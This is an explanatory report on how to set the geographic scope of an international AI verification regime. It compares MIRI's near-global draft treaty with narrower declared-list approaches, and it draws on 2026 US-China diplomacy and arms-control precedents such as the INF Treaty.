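# Setting the Geographic Scope of an International AI Verification Regime

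## What an AI verification regime would inspect, and the kinds of boundary it needs

An international AI verification regime would let the parties to an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence check that the others keep it. States would declare their large computing sites, monitor one another's sites from outside, and send inspectors into some of them. Every such regime needs a boundary, which is a rule that sets which places, facilities or operators the inspectors may examine. No binding international regime of this kind exists as of December 2026. Anyone designing one can draw on draft agreements, technical studies, some national and European rules written for other purposes, and a long record of arms control bargaining over inspection areas.

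A wide boundary requires states to open military and commercial sites to foreign inspectors, and the burden falls unevenly because states hold very unequal shares of the world's computing power. A narrow one leaves room for displacement, the movement of restricted activity to places outside the boundary.

### Why the proposals center on data centers

Developers train a large AI model by passing enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its outputs. This process is all arithmetic, so the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

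No ordinary computer can do that much work. Developers use specialized chips, and a common unit for counting them is the H100-equivalent. This is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 320 years to complete 10²⁵ operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 1,300 chips running at their rated speed, or about 3,250 if they average only 40 percent of it because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. A run ten times as large needs ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

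The chips also have to work together, each handling a share of the same computation and continually exchanging results with the others. Developers therefore connect them with very fast links, usually in one building or a few neighboring ones. A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one computation. Unlike software, which can cross a border in minutes and leave little trace, a cluster needs a physical site, electricity and cooling, and its chips have to be shipped there.

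Each of these needs leaves a trace. Wasil and colleagues point to infrared imaging, which can detect the heat of a large computing site even when the site is hidden from view, and to commercial satellites sharp enough to show specialized cooling units. A good measurement of the electricity reaching a building gives a rough estimate of the operations its chips perform. Customs records may show a region importing far more chips than its known sites could use. Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to evade every method. A builder can go underground, pump waste heat into a large body of water, put the data center inside a power plant, or use older or locally made chips. They add that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. They drew their methods from published work and informal interviews, so their survey is good evidence of what could reveal a site but much weaker evidence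 of how often a search would succeed against a state trying to hide one.

Wasil and colleagues take verifying an agreement to mean being able to detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator gains any meaningful advantage and reliably enough that a violation would very probably come to light. They consider two kinds of violation. One is an unauthorized data center, such as a site above an agreed size, which inspectors would have to find by searching territory. The other is an unauthorized training run, which may take place in a known building. Detecting it means finding out what known machines have been doing, and satellites are of little help with that.

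The survey sorts its ten methods by the consent they need. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to check compliance from outside; Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, customs data and financial records. None of these requires the suspected state's approval or has to stop at a treaty boundary. Some hardware methods could also work across borders. A chip could report its location from any country, provided that the manufacturer built in the function and nobody has defeated it. Inspectors, however, need a right to enter data centers, chip factories and AI developers' premises, so most of the argument about geographic scope is about access.

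### Five boundaries and one training run

Suppose a company based in state A trains a model in a cloud region in state B for a customer in state C. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a cloud provider sells as a single location. In this example, the company owns the buildings. State B is the host state, the country where the data centers are. State A is the home state, the country where the company that owns or controls the computing is headquartered. State C has neither the machines nor the company, though it may end up with the model.

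Whether a training run falls within scope depends on five separate rules: which states are parties, which territory of each party counts, which facilities count, how far inspectors may go at one site, and which computations they may ask about. People who disagree about scope sometimes have different rules in mind.

What inspectors can reach depends on which states have joined the agreement. If B has joined, it can admit inspectors to the data centers. If it hasn't, they have no right to enter, even if A and C have both joined. A can still order its company to produce records, and perhaps to stop the run, but it cannot send foreign officials into B. If B is the only party, inspectors can walk through the data centers and count the chips, but they cannot reach the engineers who designed the run or many of the documents that explain it, because these are in A. C's absence does less harm to an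 inspection of the training itself. It matters more afterwards, since the customer could take delivery of the model and develop it further in C.

Even if B joins, the agreement may not cover all of its territory. Arms-control lawyers call the territory where a treaty's limits and inspections apply its zone of application, and this zone can be smaller than the state that signed. Suppose B accepts inspections on its mainland but excludes an offshore island, where the cloud region is located because power is cheap. B would then be complying with the agreement even though inspectors could not visit its largest cluster. A military base that A leases inside B raises a similar problem, because each government could claim that the other is responsible for it. The agreement would have to specify who is responsible for such places.

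The agreement also has to define which facilities it covers, and the unit of counting can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a cloud region has four buildings with 6,000 H100-equivalents each, and the agreement covers anything above 10,000. If each building is counted separately, none is subject to inspection. If fast links join the buildings into one cluster and the rule counts by cluster, the total is 24,000 and all four are covered. At 40 percent of rated speed, that cluster would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. A single building, which would be exempt if counted separately, would need about seven weeks. Counting every chip in a cloud region can cover too much, since the total may include thousands of chips that serve unrelated customers and lack connections fast enough for joint training.

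Suppose that the agreement does count clusters. B reports the site and opens it to inspection, which makes it a declared facility. Inspectors can then visit it under a standing schedule or quota, which is called a routine inspection. If A suspects that B has another cluster in an undeclared warehouse, routine inspections won't cover it. A would need a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where one party suspects a violation. An agreement can provide for routine inspections but not challenge inspections, in which case the facilities boundary includes only what the host state chose to declare.

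The inspection perimeter is the line on the ground within which a particular inspection may take place. Suppose inspectors enter the first building, count its chips, and notice a bundle of fiber-optic cable running to the second building, part of which B's defense ministry rents. If the perimeter follows the walls of the first building, they cannot learn whether the two halls form one cluster. A perimeter around the whole campus would let them find out, but it would also bring foreign inspectors to the door of a military tenant. The agreement may include every relevant state and list every large cluster, and still fail over where inspectors can go within a site.

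The last boundary concerns the computations. Inspectors at a data center can learn a good deal about its capacity from the racks, cables and cooling equipment, but they cannot see which programs ran there in the past. Wasil and colleagues think inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorized training runs. They list developer inspections as a separate method, which would include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code review. In the example, inspectors would visit the company's offices in A as well as the machines in B.

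An agreement would need to specify what inspectors may ask when they have access to such records. The customer in C may have supplied confidential data, and other firms rent chips in the same buildings for work that may have nothing to do with advanced AI. An agreement could confine inspectors to training runs above a certain number of FLOP, but they can hardly identify the large runs without learning at least the size of the others. The company could also do half of the training in B and finish it in another country, keeping each half below the limit. To catch this under a rule about computations, inspectors would have to follow the run from site to site, so they would depend on cooperation from every state involved.

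Because the five rules are separate, governments can trade a concession on one for a demand on another. A government that refuses to let foreigners read its companies' training records might accept a chip count at every large site. Two rivals might grant each other deep access to a handful of buildings under an agreement that no other state joins. "Global" is also an incomplete description of a regime, because an agreement joined by every state might allow inspections of only ten buildings, while one between two states might allow them at any building in either country.

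### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but so far to little else. At their summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) printed the two governments' texts together. They differ mainly in vocabulary, because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel would be used for, and in mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the notification mechanism was not yet operational. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said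 that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

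None of this gives inspectors access to any site. Before Shenzhen, Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue that went further than the September texts, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It included an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, but each government would still choose what information to hand over. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise about military decisions would work in practice.

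The American position on international institutions is another obstacle. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate rules for safety. The next test is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, near Miami. It will take place on 14 and 15 December, and Trump expects to meet Xi there, according to enikos.gr's *G20*, a Greek news report that draws on the Associated Press. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new bodies for AI oversight, while Canada had signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, so a communiqué from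 Miami could make an inspectorate easier or harder to propose but could not establish one.

In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, domestic White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Four positions on the boundary

No regime exists yet, and four quite different designs recur. The first would cover every country and every sizeable cluster of AI chips, as a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, proposes. The second would start with a declared list of large data centers in a few states and leave smaller sites and other countries for later. The third would attach the rules to the company, the cloud customer or the chip, wherever the computing takes place. US chip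 export rules and EU law offer partial models for this. The fourth, zonal inspection, would divide a country into zones and open only some of them to inspectors, with the other side usually choosing which.

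## Covering every country and every sizeable cluster of AI chips

The case for near-total coverage rests on the harm a single failure would do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), which its draft treaty defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The four authors work at MIRI and believe that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. If they are right, an ASI would be just as dangerous whichever country's developers built it.

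Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough figures for reaching the current frontier, and they admit that they do not know how far superintelligence lies beyond it. They are more pessimistic about the risk than many experts, but they do not ask readers to share that view. They note that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

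A comparison with nuclear weapons shows why the premise leads to such a wide boundary. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Four exceptions in half a century is a respectable record for a treaty against bombs, but on MIRI's premise a single exception to a treaty against superintelligence would be total failure. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would get a good deal of protection from a regime that covered nine-tenths of the world's AI chips, and might think covering the rest not worth the intrusion. But if one unsupervised project can kill everyone, the regime has to cover the last tenth too, because a reckless developer will go there.

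The idea is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft is much fuller, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about extinction risk from AI, calls the draft a starting point that may contain foolish mistakes. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as guesses.

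### What falls inside the boundary

Article II defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips whose combined computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to qualify. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Each of the four buildings in the earlier cloud-region example would be covered on its own, at 375 times the limit.

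Under Article V, every party has 120 days to find all the covered clusters in its jurisdiction and bring them into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. It must also submit a register of their locations, chip types and quantities, with serial numbers where it has them, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within one country, requires the inspectorate's approval and 14 days' notice from the government.

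Governments could bring chips under the regime without nationalizing anything. A large data center could stay where it is, under its present owner, once inspectors had installed their monitoring equipment. The owner of a few dozen chips might have to ship them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues reject tracking only newly made chips. Doing so would be easier, and new production may soon dwarf the existing stock, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and even if none did, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

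The draft has few rules about where AI chips may be located, although the regime is meant to track almost every rack of them. Inspectors must be able to reach the chips, and Article V gives the example of a journey of no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A party may not spread its chips over so many sites that monitoring them all becomes impossible, and it must consolidate them further if the inspectorate asks. It should also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers.

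No article of the draft agreement sets a minimum distance between data centers and cities. Scher and colleagues left such a rule out on purpose, because many data centers are already near cities and because, after a violation, others could probably shut one down without much collateral damage. In an appendix, however, they expect that some large sites may eventually have to move away from population centers. Distance matters because the draft permits military strikes on data centers as a last resort. They also mention, but do not adopt, the more drastic idea of placing key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.

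Article VII provides for continuous verification inside the declared facilities. The inspectorate can use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, and repeat runs of declared work to check the operator's account. Inspectors mainly have to distinguish training, which the agreement restricts, from inference, which means running existing models. If they cannot do so with confidence, the operator must switch the chips off.

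The limits on training are low. Article IV prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the figure Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A university in Brazil could therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to train a model on sixteen H100s for a little over a week, although the inspectorate may create exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology.

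Article VI extends the boundary to chip factories. The inspectorate would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any plant where it could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. This relies on an unusually narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If the coalition controlled these points in the supply chain, few new chips could escape tracking. The main exception Scher and colleagues name is China's domestic chip industry, but China would be a founding party.

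### The timetable for finding existing chips

Coverage would expand in stages until it was nearly total. In Appendix D, Scher and colleagues propose to begin monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. Governments would look for them using methods such as sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews and informants. Because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, Scher and colleagues expect to register most chips quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer. Their projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and most are small. They fitted this distribution to published data on AI supercomputers.

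This timetable conflicts with the treaty text, since Article V gives parties 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster. An honest government that followed the appendix could still be looking for small clusters twenty months after its legal deadline. Other parties would have trouble distinguishing its slow search from deliberate concealment, and the resulting disputes could weaken trust in the agreement's first two years, when it is lowest. The commentary on Article V raises the alternative of separate deadlines for different cluster sizes, but Scher and colleagues hesitate because a slower schedule would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

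### A council of two

Every party would belong to the coalition, but its Executive Council would consist of only the United States and China, "initially and perhaps ultimately", as MIRI puts it. The Council would appoint the head of the inspectorate, adopt the budget and set policy by consensus, and each member could veto the inspectorate's decisions. Other governments could join the Council's discussions by invitation. They could also recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed.

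The Council could also change the minimum size of cluster that the agreement covers. In an urgent case, the head of the inspectorate may change it for thirty days, after which the Council can make the change permanent. A country that had signed an agreement covering clusters above 16 H100s might then be bound by one covering clusters above 8, with no vote on the change. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it reflects where AI power lies and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to consent.

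The same arrangement weakens challenge inspections. Any party with credible information about a suspected site may request one, and inspectors may carry out up to 20 a year on a single party's territory, but each needs consensus in the Council. If American intelligence found signs of a hidden cluster in Sichuan, China could vote no. The United States could do the same for a site in Nevada, while France or India would have no vote on an inspection of its own soil. The agreement is meant to apply worldwide, but its tool for undeclared sites could fail in the two countries where, according to the paper, most frontier AI development takes place. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the paper quotes a clause that lets each party request an inspection anywhere on another's territory, but it does not address the case in which a suspected state sits on the Council.

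A veto would still leave the other government with some evidence. Inspectors would remain at declared facilities, and the inspectorate must pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. Both governments would also keep using their own satellites and other intelligence. Whistleblowers could report a secret project and claim asylum, and the veto itself would raise suspicion. But none of this would establish what is inside a building that looks suspicious from above.

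The rules on force make the gap more dangerous. An agreement designed to avert war should make it easier to inspect a building than to destroy it, but these rules could do the opposite. Article XII allows a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to the military destruction of AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but it does not need approval from the Council, which reviews such actions only afterwards. If China blocked the inspection in Sichuan, the United States would have no right to send inspectors, but it could claim a right to bomb the building if it considered its evidence strong enough. China would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack.

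Drafters could fix this by letting inspections go ahead unless both members object, or by barring a Council member from voting on inspections of its own territory. With only two members, either change would let each power send inspectors into the other up to 20 times a year, which goes far beyond anything the two governments agreed to in 2026. Adding members under the existing rule would make the problem worse, because each new member could block inspections of its own sites.

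eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, proposes a coalition of middle powers that would try to deter anyone, superpowers included, from building superintelligence. The proposal is meant to work alongside verification rules such as MIRI's Articles IV to IX. It would give more governments a part in enforcement, though a coalition without the United States or China would still need their consent to inspect anything inside them.

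### The arrangement for Taiwan

A regime that monitors chip production cannot leave out Taiwan, but Taiwan's disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest a solution based on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. It accepts inspections and safeguards at its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement and accept routine inspections, challenge inspections or both, without signing as a state.

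The precedent shows that inspectors can work in a place whose status their governments dispute. It is harder to apply to AI chips, because the draft makes membership a condition of owning or making them. Article I allows only parties to operate AI chips or the plants that produce them, subject to supervision, and Article VI sets a presumption against selling chips or manufacturing equipment to anyone outside a party state. Read literally, these rules would exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. An arrangement for Taiwan would therefore have to treat it as a party under both articles.

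That would also give China a veto over the machines that ASML ships to TSMC, because transfers of chip-making equipment between parties need consensus in the Council. China would have a vote on challenge inspections in Taiwan, while Taiwan would have none. The nuclear arrangement, as Scher and colleagues describe it, has three participants, and China is not one of them. They do not explain how Taiwan's government could accept such a large Chinese role in its most important industry. The United States might have to use its own veto on Taiwan's behalf, which would bring one of its hardest disputes with China into the Council's routine business.

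### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly all other states. If a government still refused, the coalition would have to rely on intelligence, economic pressure and ultimately force. MIRI described this part of the plan in a November 2025 post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* Members would get access to supervised computing, and poor members would also get help paying for monitoring. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment while their existing chips gradually wore out, and they might also face import bans on their AI services.

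The pressure would extend to individuals. Parties would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research in any country, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it could risk arrest. MIRI's reason is that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful moving to a country outside the agreement could matter.

Partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", MIRI argues, because a country without chips cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time. This weakens the premise that a halt must reach every country, though MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk. How much risk remains depends partly on how quickly outsiders learn to do more with the chips they have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If research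 outside the coalition kept up that pace, after two years a fixed stock of chips would be as useful as a stock nine times larger is today. MIRI thinks that a country short of chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage in this way. But in December 2025 the same team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis suggesting that developers who are catching up may improve much faster than many had expected. If so, denying chips to outsiders would delay them for less time than the plan assumes.

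### Cost, authoritarian misuse and political will

Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They answer that racing toward superintelligence is worse, and that people could go on using existing models. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) notes that the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less. The comparison illustrates how much a threatened country will spend, but it does not estimate what this agreement would cost. It also assumes that superintelligence poses a comparable threat, which is disputed, whereas the Allies faced an enemy whose armies had already crossed borders.

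Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralized chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. They think the present course is more dangerous, because the first people to control an obedient superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten, might hold unmatched power. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear publications. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control.

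This answer is somewhat persuasive for countries with working courts. But near-total coverage would require the same apparatus in countries without them, and the 16-chip limit would extend it to university departments and small firms. Article IX requires every party to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to forbidden subjects and punishes those who work on them. A dictatorship could comply fully and still use the agency against its critics. The answer therefore depends heavily on the claim that superintelligence is near and uncontrollable, and a reader who doubts that claim has much less reason to accept the trade.

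The draft's many treaty precedents provide limited support. Scher and colleagues themselves say that precedent can show that governments are able to adopt a measure, but not that the measure will work for AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. It proposes new forms of governance, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

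Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, and MIRI names an alarming near miss or a surge of public support as possible triggers. MIRI cites rivals who joined forces against a common threat, including Athens and Sparta, who fought Persia together, and China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These cases make cooperation between Washington and Beijing conceivable, but they do not show that it is likely, because they all involved a hostile army, and MIRI grants that superintelligence is not an external enemy of that kind.

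In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to the full agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The two powers would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, warn each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers. They would then negotiate limits and test verification together, and other states would increasingly take part. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage.

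The dialogue and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages. But neither government has promised to disclose where its data centers are, a step that comes well before inspections in MIRI's sequence.

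## Starting with a declared list of large data centers in a few states

In MIRI's staged scenario, the United States and China tell each other the locations of their data centers long before the full agreement takes effect. Supporters of a narrower scope would build the first regime around that exchange. A few states would declare their largest AI data centers, and inspectors would visit only those sites. The regime could add smaller sites and other countries later.

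The first argument for starting with a declared list of large data centers is that few organizations can train a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because almost nobody else can afford the chips. He thought that by 2030 a single training run might use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people. A site like that is hard to hide, and Belfield gives the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus that gets its power from the nuclear plant beside it.

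A short list should also be cheap to inspect. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis from Uppsala University. At that rate, a little over two per facility, a list of 50 data centers would need about 115 visits a year. Inspectors would be hard to recruit, however, because staff at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An agency that could hire only a few such engineers might still cover a few dozen sites well.

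A model or a trade secret might leak from any site that admits inspectors. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. A regime that covered only the largest clusters would give most firms no reason to lobby against it, though the few it did cover would be among the richest, with the most to protect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is less worried about disclosing the sites' locations. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

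Baker's main argument for starting small is that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections at first covered only research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspect long-range ones, where more was at stake. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the will. These cases show that small regimes can grow, but they grew slowly. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to produce a model agreement on inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so a list of data centers would have to grow much faster than nuclear inspections did.

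How much the gaps in the list matter depends on what the parties fear. If a single missed project is a total failure, as MIRI assumes, a short list is nearly worthless. But two governments might only want to avoid surprising each other. The defense website War on the Rocks has examined a US-China agreement under which each side would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of it. Such a deal is plausible if both expect AI development to continue, neither believes that a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to respond would outweigh any gain from concealment. A list that covered most of a rival's capacity would then be worth having, since a project small enough to miss would bring little advantage. If a large lead is decisive, hiding a project becomes far more attractive and the same gaps look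 dangerous.

### Allies or rivals

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA and asks whether China should belong. Bringing all the leading countries into one body would reduce the risk that they undercut each other on safety. He weighs this against the general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to US chip export controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. He concludes that an agency of US allies without China is more likely.

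A group of that kind has since begun to form, though for another purpose. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories include Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. Belfield counts all four, along with the United States, among the places that dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. The declaration covers theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure, but not inspections of one another's data centers. China's Foreign Ministry responded that Beijing opposes closed, exclusive groupings.

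An allied list would be easier to negotiate, and inspectors could practice on sites whose owners had little reason to deceive them. But it would give the United States and China no information about each other's data centers. They would have to exchange lists to get that. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel the two countries agreed to in September have no verification or enforcement. It suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy between rivals. The two countries could start by exchanging data center lists as another such measure, and add inspections later.

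*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, also concentrates on these two countries. It examines how broad goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that another country can check, and discusses three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. How much access inspectors need depends largely on the claim, because checking a limit on chips requires counting them, while checking a limit on training requires records of what the chips did. The paper does not present any arrangement as ready for use. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding terms that both governments can accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and companies.

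### What would go on the list

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. This boundary falls near the scale of the most powerful training runs of 2024 and far above MIRI's sixteen chips. It would let governments set rules for frontier models without intruding on smaller projects. It would also limit the harm from verification itself, which Baker and colleagues worry could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. The working paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and has not had formal peer review.

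Verification can be divided into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that an operator's models came from the training it reported, and that the models have the properties it claims. They also have to account for all the computing that known data centers did, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. A list of declared data centers gives inspectors the access they need for all but the last check.

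Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry out the checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them, but the other methods need relatively little preparation. Checks on listed data centers that began in the next year or two would therefore rely heavily on what employees were willing to reveal.

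Baker's own 2023 study has a similar target, training on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, but its geographic scope extends wherever the chips go. An appendix outlines a hypothetical system for detecting attempts to send cutting-edge chips to undeclared sites, run them there, or tamper with them at known sites. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about the same as or less than what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. This holds only if ordinary commercial chips can't be used to get around the rules, because inspectors would otherwise have to track those too.

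Belfield would move more slowly and inspect less. His agency would first monitor compliance remotely, for instance by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and would send auditors to data centers only in its last phase. The auditors would visit only the largest clusters, and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. He contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Under that plan, the list would consist of countries whose regulation met the standard, and international inspectors would have less reason to enter a particular building.

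Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argue that verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones, because they assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would make his own plans much less compelling. They disagree partly because Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst in order to find designs that would survive it, while Belfield assumes that the trends of the past decade will continue. The Oxford report is therefore not evidence that small sites already matter. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that exempting less powerful hardware would make an agreement much easier to implement, though it would leave a significant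 proportion of AI work outside the rules, at least at first.

### The 133 sites of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the clearest precedent for a regime that limits inspections to listed sites. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors could visit only the 133 sites on the treaty's list. If American intelligence had suspected that missiles were hidden in an unlisted depot, inspectors would have had no right to inspect it.

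Inspectors had much deeper access at two factories. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side used satellites to monitor the rest of the other's territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list the INF Treaty among the treaties that legalized satellite surveillance by forbidding the parties to interfere with it.

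Baker finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty and later treaties on long-range missiles. But he also counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so the systems faced few tests, and his count would miss any successful deception. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile, INF inspections had ended thirteen years earlier, and the evidence came from intelligence rather than visits to listed sites.

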